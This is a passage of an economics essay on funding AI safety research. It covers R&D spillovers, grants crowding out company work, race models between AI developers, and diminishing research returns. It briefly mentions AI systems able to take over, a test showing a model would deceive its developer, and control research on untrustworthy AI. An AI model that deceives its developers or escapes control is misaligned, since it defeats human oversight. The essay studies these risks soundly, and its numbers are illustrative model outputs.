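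These rates are based on the assumption that a government can tell safety research from other research. If a government paid two thirds of the cost of a company's safety work, the company would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary product development as safety work.

The amount of sharing also depends on who does the work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done. Universities usually publish their results, so a move towards companies probably lowers β, while a move towards non-profits may not.

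### Using other people's research takes research

In the example so far, a company can do no research and still make full use of its rivals' results. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they used that phrase for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it. They thought this ability depended largely on what the firm already knew.

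In the example, suppose all three companies publish everything, but a company with s units of its own research can use only a fraction s/(s + 7) of what the others publish. With no research of its own it can use nothing, and with seven units it can use half. Buying research now gives a company both a new result and a better grasp of its rivals' results. Each company buys seven units and can use half of the 14 that its rivals buy, which gives it 14 in all.

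| | Each company buys | Bought in total | Knowledge each company has | Combined surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 9 | 27 | 9 | $42.1 million |
| Sharing, results easy to use | 3 | 9 | 9 | $60.1 million |
| Sharing, results hard to use | 7 | 21 | 14 | $60.2 million |

Companies end up slightly better off when their rivals' results are harder to use, because they free-ride less. People outside the companies gain much more, because every company ends up with 50% more knowledge.

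Sharing still lowers total research in this example, from 27 units to 21. Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers can instead raise the amount of research an industry does. That could happen here only if other companies' results were so hard to use that nine units of a company's own research let it use less than a tenth of its rivals' work, and even then the increase would be tiny. In data on American business units, Cohen and Levinthal found a positive effect of spillovers in two groups of industries, though they did not regard this as a direct test of their model.

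Their argument changes how we should judge some apparent duplication. A company that repeats a competitor's published interpretability experiment may learn nothing new about AI models, but its staff learn how the method works and where it fails, and they can then use the competitor's next paper. Outsiders can't easily tell how much repetition a team needs for this. A team that repeats an experiment because the competitor withheld the details is working to recover information that a fuller paper could have supplied.

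### Separating useful knowledge from lost sales

When one firm does more research, other firms may gain by learning from it or lose customers to it. A study that measured only the net effect could find almost none even if both effects were large. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two by separately measuring how close American firms were in technology and in the markets they served.

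They measured how close firms were in technology by comparing the kinds of patents they held. On the simplest version of the measure, two firms with the same mix of patents score 1, and two with no patent classes in common score 0. If each firm has half its patents in one shared class and the other half in a class of its own, they score 0.5. They measured closeness in markets the same way, using each firm's sales in different industries. A firm that makes medical scanners and one that makes cameras might be close in technology but have few customers in common.

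Each firm's exposure to useful knowledge is the total research of all other firms, weighted by how close they are in technology. Its exposure to competition is the same total weighted by how close they are in their markets. Firms' research may rise together because a whole field has become promising, so Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which affect research spending regardless of how promising a field is. They concluded that the knowledge effect was larger than the competition effect, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

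*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. It estimated that additional research returns 57.7% a year to society and 13.6% to the firm that does it. The firm's return is 24% of society's, which corresponds roughly to a g of 0.24. Research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's market value and productivity, while research by its competitors lowered its market value and the number of patents it produced.

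They also found that firms did more research when technologically similar firms or competitors did more. A 10% rise in research by technologically similar firms went with a 12.5% rise in a firm's own research relative to its sales, and a 10% rise by competitors went with a 5.4% rise. If free riding were the main response to other firms' research, we would expect a fall. The rise is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's argument, but firms would also increase their research together if their field suddenly looked promising. When the economists used the tax incentives to deal with this problem, the estimated effect of similar firms' research on market value fell by two thirds.

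These results make it likely that private companies underinvest in research on average, even after subtracting the business they take from one another. They are much weaker evidence about safety research at a few AI companies. The studies measure benefits in sales and productivity, so they leave out the benefit of preventing a disaster. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research brings smaller benefits to society because those firms tend to work in technological niches. But a small safety group may choose a niche because the large companies ignore it, and its work could become important to them later.

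### Paying for work that a company would have done

A charity that funds safety research may achieve less than it seems to if companies cut their own research when they receive results from elsewhere. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about AI. Safety work benefits a company commercially, so the company will spend on it until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If somebody else does part of that work, the company can stop paying for it.

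The three companies behave this way when they can easily use published results. If a charity pays for three units and publishes them, each company still wants nine in total, so it buys three fewer.

| | Company research before the grant | Company research after | Each company's knowledge before | Each company's knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, results easy to use | 27 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
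| Sharing, results easy to use | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Sharing, results hard to use | 21 | 20.5 | 14 | 15.1 |

In the first two rows, nobody ends up safer. Under secrecy, the charity's $3 million saves the companies $9 million, which they can spend on more powerful models. The forum post mentions this side effect but describes it as minor because safety budgets are small.

A large enough grant would increase the companies' knowledge. If the charity published 12 units, the companies would buy none and each would have 12, three more than the nine they would have had without the grant. Spence's subsidy works better when companies share their results, because it makes each additional unit cheaper for them. With $19.3 million, the charity could cover two thirds of the cost of 29 units. If it spent the same money on its own research, each company would have only 19.3 units.

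The post recommends work that commercial incentives would not produce, such as ambitious alignment research, policy advocacy, and ways to verify that countries are complying with an AI treaty. It says this mistake has probably not wasted much money so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to the most serious risks. The incidents of 2026 gave them more reason, so a grant that would have increased the total amount of safety work two years ago may now replace work that companies would have funded themselves.

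### When substitution is only partial

The result is very different in the last row of the table, where companies need research of their own to use published work. There, the charity's three units replace only half a unit of theirs. The published results give each company more to learn from, and so more reason to do research, which largely offsets its reduced need to find things out for itself. How far a grant substitutes for company research therefore depends on how easily a company can use the result. A finished tool that blocks a known attack may replace an engineer's work almost completely, while a new theory of why models deceive people may need a team to develop it.

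Outside research can also differ from company research that has the same label. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that alignment needs focused attention and that people pursuing other goals will probably not help much with its central problems. If that is right, a company's commercial safety work is a poor replacement for work aimed at catastrophes, even when both are called interpretability or monitoring.

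Suppose companies value only half of what a charity publishes, because the rest concerns dangers they would not pay to prevent. If the charity publishes four units of research, each secretive company cuts its own research by two units, from nine to seven. The company then has 11 units, two more than before, so half of the charity's grant has added to the company's total.

Publishing a result early can also be useful even if companies would eventually have produced it themselves. Suppose the knowledge brings its benefits evenly over five years, the companies would start work only a year from now, and they can use published results at once. If the charity publishes three units today, the three companies gain $8.3 million during that year and outsiders gain $16.6 million, even if the companies later reduce their own research by the full amount. If the companies would have started in two months,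 the combined gain is $4.2 million, only a little more than the grant. This fits the forum post's warning about research that a company might produce within a couple of months.

Published results also reach companies that would never have done the work. A fourth company might value S units at only ln(1 + S) million dollars, perhaps because few of its customers care about safety. Its first unit would be worth $0.69 million, so it would buy none. If the leading companies keep their research secret, the charity's three units would raise the fourth company's knowledge from zero to three units and prevent $28 million of harm to outsiders. That benefit alone may justify the grant, even if the other three companies cut their research by as much as they receive.

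But a company without safety researchers may be unable to use a paper. Under the learning formula above, it would buy about a quarter of a unit of research and end up with 0.4 units of knowledge instead of three. A charity could probably help such companies more by paying for working software and for people to help install it.

Outside research can even lead companies to start their own. Trout traces research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems to a 2024 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and others outside the large companies, which later took up the work. The break-ins of 2026 were an obvious reason for the companies' interest, so we cannot attribute all of it to the outside research. But the researchers developed their methods before companies had a strong commercial reason to want them, which is when substitution does the least damage.

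The forum post's argument is therefore more useful as a question to ask about each grant than as a rule about whole subfields. A funder needs to know which companies would have done the work without the grant, how soon, and whether they would have published it. The post says that people who care about the gravest risks should still take safety jobs at companies, because others may make a model look safe on the available measures without fixing the underlying problem.

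### Could preventing incidents be harmful?

The post's more disputed argument concerns warning signs, meaning visible failures that make companies, governments and the public take the risks more seriously. Safety work that prevents these failures may also prevent the response to them, so less safety work happens later. Once AI systems can take over the world, a failure may leave no chance to respond. The post therefore suggests that work that mainly reduces warning signs before that point may be useless or even slightly harmful.

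Suppose an incident leads courts and customers to make each of the three companies bear half the harm it does to outsiders. As with the liability rule above, each company then wants 19 units of knowledge instead of nine. The extra knowledge prevents $42 million of harm to outsiders, not counting the cost of the additional research. The incident therefore reduces total harm if it does less than $42 million of harm itself. Someone who thinks the extra knowledge might prevent human extinction would value it far above $42 million and accept much worse incidents.

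This calculation assumes that the incident produces a useful response, but companies might fix only the particular fault that embarrassed them, or a government might rush through a bad law. The post suggests that more advocacy could improve the response, since politicians who understand an incident in detail are more likely to act on it. It also says that small early failures might prompt safety work that prevents larger, more persuasive ones, which it gives as one reason to think that preventing incidents does little harm.

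Safety work can also produce warnings without anyone being hurt. A monitoring system may detect an attempted break-in that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and a laboratory test may show, before a model is deployed, that it would deceive its developer. Research that makes failures easier to see could therefore strengthen the response hoped for in the post, but suppressing only the most visible failures might weaken it.

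Uncertainty about timing is a reason to prevent failures rather than let them happen as warnings. The post argues that good control measures become very important once AI systems are able to take over, and acknowledges that we may not know when that is. A company that starts developing those measures only when it needs them may not have them ready in time. Deliberately leaving a gap in protection to get a warning would also expose people to a risk they had not agreed to. The argument gives a funder some reason to prefer work that reveals problems over work that merely hides them, but it is a weak reason to withhold a safeguard that would prevent serious harm.

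## How the race to build advanced AI affects safety spending

The races described so far were for safety results, and finding one sooner was a benefit. AI companies are also racing to build more capable systems, and safety research takes staff and computers that could speed up that work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan describes a company that uses 50% of its computing power to develop more capable models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. To double its safety research, the company would have to give up a tenth of its capability research or a ninth of its services to customers.

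Safety work can speed up development and still involve a trade-off between safety and speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that this happens when the work adds less speed than the company's other spending would. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots more useful, so companies gave up little by paying for it. They give up more by testing for extra months because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, a company that delays a release may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

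### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system, and later models of AI races build on it. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. Each team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

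Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es to it. But it also adds 0.01 to the chance of a catastrophe in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

and if this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own system riskier.

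The table gives the chance of a catastrophe when e is 1 and μ is 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about skill raises the risk because teams can adjust their safety to their position. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to have a chance of winning. If everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team can be only as safe as its lead allows, so at an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 means a 60% chance of catastrophe.

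Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than neglecting safety. If μ is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams neglect safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With three teams whose skills are public, halving e lowers the risk in the table from 53% to 32%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

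### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot buy more skill or more safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a company uses P units for performance and S units for safety, it gets

performance = B × Pᵇ

safety = A × Sᵃ ÷ (performance)ᶿ.

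A and B measure how productive the company is. The exponents a and b measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ (theta) measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Safety here is the odds that the company avoids causing a catastrophe, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, so that quadrupling the computing power used for performance doubles performance. If a company doubles its computing power for both safety and performance and θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a catastrophe rise from 4 (an 80% chance) to 4.8 (83%). If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to 3.4 (77%), because the more capable system needs more safety work than the company has added.

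When companies are alike, cheaper computing makes a catastrophe less likely if θ is below a/b and more likely if θ is above it. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less evidence on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does, so we can't yet tell which case applies to real companies.

A small discount for only one company can also lower safety. But if the discount is large enough, the company's rivals can hardly compete, and it can win while still spending heavily on safety. A smaller gift of computing power is less reliable, because the company can use the chips to improve performance instead. A funder that wants more safety research may need a way to check how the company uses them.

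### More companies and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects how they divide resources between speed and safety. The companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Putting resources into speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it is built.

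When more than a certain number of companies are racing to build AGI, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose ten companies are racing, success is worth $100 billion to the winner, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company $400 billion. Even the winner would lose $50 billion on average, so all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out while the other nine keep racing still faces the catastrophe. Staying in gives it a one in ten chance of a prize worth $70 billion on average, so it gains $7 billion as long as its presence does not raise the risk.

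In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the same number of companies. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because companies then spend more on both safety and speed. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few companies.

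Reducing the number of companies would slow the race in this model, but a merger could also remove an independent check on each company's safety claims. The model does not include that loss.

### When rivals would stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined when two profit-seeking firms would stop in this way. In their model, each firm improves its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. The monthly chance of a catastrophe depends on the more advanced firm's technology. That risk disappears once both firms stop, and they can keep profiting from what they have built.

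A firm deciding whether to continue compares the hazard with the percentage by which another month's progress would raise its profits. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a month and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. A firm without a serious rival would stop after 10 months if another month's progress would add 2% to its profits. If the same progress would add 3% when a rival is level, two firms that see each other's decisions will both have stopped by month 20. Neither would want to continue past that point if the other stopped, and each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too.

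This reasoning depends on firms noticing quickly when a rival stops and trusting it to act rationally. If they notice too slowly, or if each thinks the other will probably continue no matter what, both may race until a catastrophe happens. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can make firms less willing to stop first, because each can wait until it sees the other stop.

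*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and resume AI development. Safety research, which neither firm pays for, raises the safe level of capability at a constant rate. The danger begins when the more advanced firm passes that level and continues, even during a pause, until safety catches up.

Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 6% a year, and safety advances half as fast as racing firms do. If the firms advanced only as fast as safety, their profits would rise by 3% a year without any risk. They would be better off doing this than racing forever if racing exposed them to a hazard equivalent to at least 3% a year. If safety advanced three quarters as fast as racing firms, this threshold would fall to 1.5%.

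The two firms may race even when both would be better off keeping pace. Of these two outcomes, only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only keeping pace is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours keeping pace but does not always rule out racing. Keeping pace is also harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

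### Why Gan's companies race so fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. The race begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Available computing power doubles every six months during the race, and better AI models speed up research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the hazard of catastrophe from then on. A year of safety research using 5% of computing power cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives this knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous AI models exist, but it also prolongs the risk from each existing model.

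When the three companies race, they finish in 18 months, and there is a 75% chance that one of them causes a catastrophe first. If a rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their combined expected payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%. That payoff includes only what the companies themselves have at stake, so it leaves out what customers gain from AI and most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

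Each company continues to slow down only while another month of delay reduces the total hazard by more than some minimum. Gan calls this minimum the hurdle. For a racing company, it is

nr + κ(n − 1)π,

where n is the number of companies and r is the discount rate per month. The letter κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. A common rule has a hurdle of only 0.25%, because the companies weigh all of the hazard and the prize goes to one of them whether they hurry or not.

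Two incentives create the gap between the two hurdles. A racing company counts only the third of the hazard that it bears itself, which adds 0.5 percentage points to its hurdle. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both incentives.

| Companies' situation | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
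|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, so the contest appears to account for 91% of the difference. But that share depends on which change comes first. If we first make each company count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by only another 27 points, or 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%.

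The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard it causes will accept three times as much of it for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize. The race therefore adds 7.5 points to the hurdle when companies count a third of the hazard, but only 2.5 points when they count all of it. Neither percentage is the true share, because much of the racing happens only when both incentives are present.

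Gan's inputs are illustrative and aren't meant as estimates of real risks or any company's abilities. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that the racing companies would devote 50% of their computing power to capability research. A strong contest is therefore partly built into the model, because the other incentives alone could not produce such fast racing.

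If racing instead carries a 25% risk, the contest explains 69% of the difference when Gan removes it first, 20% when he removes it second, and 44% on average. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies choose 50%. The finding that racing is much riskier than a common rule is more robust than any estimate of the contest's share of the danger.

### How companies offset extra safety work

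The earlier examples of substitution showed that companies may cut their own safety research when somebody else provides it. Gan's model suggests that even if companies keep doing the same safety research, they may develop AI faster once it is safer to do so.

Gan tested this by requiring all three companies to devote a larger share of their computing power to safety.

| Required safety share | Capability research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule on research |
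|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share to 25% lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, which would be a very large benefit by ordinary standards. But most of the risk remains, because each company still gains from getting ahead. Combining that share with a common rule on capability research lowers the risk to 4.1%.

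Gan's model probably overstates how much companies would speed up. In the last row, they devote 75% of their computing power to capability research and 25% to safety, which leaves none for serving customers. They accept this because the model's payoff leaves out revenue from customers, which a real company needs to pay for its research.

Companies also speed up when each unit of safety research becomes more productive. If it produces 25% more knowledge, the companies raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if they had kept their original pace. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. A funder who judged a safety method only by how much it reduced the danger of existing models would miss this effect.

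Gan applies the results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In the model, audits that improve safety work can lower the risk without slowing the race. The model does not cover how well the audits would work, including whether they might find a flaw that leads a company to delay.

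### Publishing capability findings and safety findings

In Gan's model, companies would slow to the same pace as under a common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. No company could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve its odds of winning the prize. Each company's research would also advance the technology they all share, and the company would weigh all the extra hazard against the benefit of finishing sooner. Removing the contest alone would leave capability research at 0.33% of computing power, but full publication would lower it to 0.06%.

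This result depends on companies publishing everything immediately. A company that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and one that keeps its best methods private can still win by working faster. Gan also leaves out the possibility that foreign competitors could use what the companies publish. The result therefore gives little support to releasing capability methods one at a time while the rest of the race continues.

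Sharing safety findings, unlike sharing capability findings, does not take away a company's lead in capability. Companies would know more about avoiding a catastrophe, but each would still gain by finishing first. Gan says the two kinds of publication have different effects but models only the sharing of capability findings. His results for more productive safety research are the nearest guide to the effects of sharing safety findings. If sharing gave every company 25% more safety knowledge from the same work, faster racing would cancel about a quarter of the benefit, but everyone would still be safer.

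### Where the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's skill. Jensen and colleagues cite another model, by Emery-Xu and others, in which making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The results differ partly because of when teams choose how safe to be. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they choose only once, so information can only help them decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that sees its rival slow down can respond by slowing down too.

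The models also differ on what one cautious company can achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, according to UChicago Harris, rivals slow down when one company makes a believable promise of caution, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, if one company cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals might speed up in response to a little restraint. Gan also expects voluntary promises about speed to fail, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that companies can sometimes restrain each other if the danger is high enough and each can see what the other is doing.

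More companies generally mean more risk in these models, though the reason isn't always that each company races harder. In Gan's main version, the share of computing power used for capability research rises from 11% with two companies to 50% with three and 95% with four. If each additional company instead brings its own separate hazard, each may devote less to capability research as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

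None of these models shows how often companies repeat each other's safety research. Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a level of caution, and in Jensen and colleagues' model, companies can't use one another's results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study how much companies spend on safety rather than whether they study the same problems. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. In Gan's model, each company does a fixed amount of safety research and has no separate topics to choose from.

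Adding shared safety findings to these models could change the results in either direction. Companies that stopped repeating one another's work could learn more without slowing down. But they might also free ride by doing less safety research themselves, and use the computing power they saved to develop AI faster. Both responses could reduce the benefit of sharing.

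## How easy results run out

Research can become less productive even when nobody is racing or keeping secrets, because researchers tend to find the easier results first. A team that enters a field this year may therefore achieve less than an equally good team that entered three years ago. To judge whether the field has too many researchers, we need to separate this effect from duplication among people working at the same time.

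Economists usually do this with a formula from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers, A is the number of ideas people have already found, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive research is in general.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the number of new ideas grows when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas, so each produces half as much. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, call this fall in output per researcher "stepping on toes".

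The exponent φ (phi) describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones, and it combines two opposite effects. Earlier results can make later ones easier to find (standing on shoulders), or they can leave only harder ones behind (fishing out). φ is positive when the first effect is larger and negative when the second is. With the same number of researchers, doubling the stock of past ideas raises yearly output by 41% if φ is 0.5 and lowers it by 29% if φ is −0.5.

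Stepping on toes and fishing out can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a field has four times as many researchers and four times as many accumulated results as it had five years ago, but still produces the same number of new results each year. Output per researcher has fallen by three quarters. If λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, each effect has halved output per researcher. But the fall would be the same if λ were 1 and φ were −1. In that case, none of the fall comes from stepping on toes, and a smaller field would also have used up the easy results, only later.

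Jones proposed his model because many earlier ones predicted that economies with more researchers would grow faster, which did not fit the record of industrialised countries. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers adds a smaller percentage to the stock of ideas each year. The stock can keep growing at a steady percentage only if the number of researchers keeps growing too. If that number grows at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate settles at λ/(1 − φ) times that rate.

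### A pool of forty results

Suppose a field contains 40 results that are all equally easy to find. Each researcher finds any given undiscovered result at a rate of 0.02 a year, so at first each researcher finds results at a rate of 0.8 a year. Ten researchers find about 7 of the 40 in the first year. Forty researchers find about 22 in the first year but only 10 in the second, so their output per head falls from 0.55 results to 0.25.

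The number of researchers is the same in both years, so this fall comes entirely from fishing out. Ten researchers would take four years to find the same 22 results. In their fifth year they would find 0.33 each, compared with 0.73 in their first.

If nobody publishes until the end of the year, the researchers also duplicate some of each other's results. Forty researchers then make about 32 discoveries in the first year, of which 10 are repeats. Ten researchers make about 8, of which fewer than one is a repeat.

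A growing field can look healthiest in the year it uses up its easy results fastest. If ten researchers work in the first year and forty in each of the next two, the field produces about 7 results, then 18, then 8. Total output more than doubles in the second year, although output per researcher has already fallen from 0.73 to 0.45.

The pool may also refill, because a new result can raise questions nobody could have asked before. If every two results make one new result of the same difficulty possible, forty researchers find 26 in the first year and 18 in the second. If every result makes another possible, the pool never shrinks, and they find 32 every year. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* notes that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones, but that leading growth models mostly leave this out. Ten methods form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, though most pairs may be useless.

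### When some results are easier than others

Output falls faster at first if the results differ in difficulty. Suppose 20 of the 40 results are easy, with a rate of 0.035 per researcher, and 20 are hard, with a rate of 0.005. The average is still 0.02. The table shows what 40 researchers find.

| Year | All equally easy | Per head | Easy results found | Hard results found | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
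| 1 | 22.0 | 0.55 | 15.1 | 3.6 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.06 |

Output per head falls by 64% from the first year to the second, compared with 55% when all the results are equally easy. After that it falls more slowly, because hard results take longer to run out. Projecting the early decline forward would therefore underestimate output in later years.

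The easiest results also have the least acceleration value, because somebody else would soon have found them. When one of the forty researchers finds an easy result, the other 39 would have taken another nine months on average to find it, compared with another five years for a hard result. Easy results make up 81% of what the field finds in its first year, but they account for only 37% of the time that its researchers save one another.

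A near deadline narrows this gap. Under the earlier race formula, finding a hard result is worth five times as much as finding an easy one when ρ is 0.1, but only twice as much when ρ is 1. This assumes that both results are equally useful once found. An easy result that many later projects depend on may be worth finding quickly, since those projects can then start sooner.

### Measuring whether ideas are harder to find

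Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for falling research productivity across the economy. They chose a measure of progress in each area, such as the yield of a crop, and divided its yearly percentage growth by the number of researchers trying to improve it. To estimate that number, they divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Each researcher's contribution to growth also fell in the paper's other cases, including corn, soybeans, cotton, wheat and medical research.

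Chips kept improving despite falling productivity because companies kept hiring researchers. We can't tell from the fall alone how much of it came from fishing out. If λ is 0.5, having 18 times as many researchers would by itself cut each one's contribution by a factor of about 4. Only the remaining factor of 4 would have to come from the growing stock of past ideas.

One objection is that a field can decline while new fields replace it. Research on vacuum tubes could have yielded less and less even as computers kept improving, because engineers had moved on to transistors. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied firms, which can move to new products when old ones stop improving, and found that research productivity was falling there too. But data on firms can still miss progress that comes from entirely new firms.

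Another objection is to measuring growth in percentages. *Should-Read*, a short comment from Equitable Growth on an earlier version of the paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but questions why it should be the benchmark. If a team of plant breeders adds 2 bushels to a field's yield every year, growth is 2% when the yield is 100 bushels and 1% when it reaches 200. The team's measured productivity has halved, although it adds as much grain each year as before.

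The choice matters a great deal for chips, whose density doubled roughly 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8, so standing on shoulders was much stronger than fishing out. Each generation of chips made it easier to add components, but not easy enough for the same number of researchers to double the density again.

Expected harm prevented may be a better measure of safety research than percentages or simple counts. Halving a 10% risk of catastrophe and halving a 5% risk are both 50% reductions, but the first prevents twice as much expected harm. A field could therefore keep cutting risk by the same percentage while preventing less expected harm each time.

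### Does the economy do too little research?

Stepping on toes tends to cause too much research, as in the fishing example, while standing on shoulders tends to cause too little, because a firm does not count the help it gives to future researchers. Jones and Williams tried to find out which of these distortions, among others, is largest.

Jones and Williams's 1997 paper starts from studies that compare productivity growth across industries with different levels of research spending. These studies suggest that an extra dollar of research returns about 30 cents a year to its own industry, and often much more when the estimates include gains to other industries that use the results. Jones and Williams showed that, on a path of steady growth, such estimates are if anything too low. The main part of the return is inversely proportional to the amount of research, so with four times as much research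 it would be about 7.5%. That is close to the 7% a year they took as the long-run return on shares, so they concluded that the best amount of research was at least four times the actual amount.

This calculation needs no separate estimate of duplication, since the measured returns already reflect it. But it doesn't explain why there is too little research, and it depends on the accuracy of the studies. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999), Jones and Williams therefore built a model of the economy with four distortions and chose its inputs to match data on growth, prices and research. The table shows how much research spending would change if each distortion were removed while the others remained.

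| Distortion | Leads to | Change in research if it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors capture only part of what users gain | Too little research | Up 140% |
| Inventors are not paid for helping later researchers | Too little research | Up 16% to 36% |
| New products take profits from older ones | Too much research | Down 24% |
| More research at one time means more duplication | Too much research | Down 50% if λ is 0.5 |

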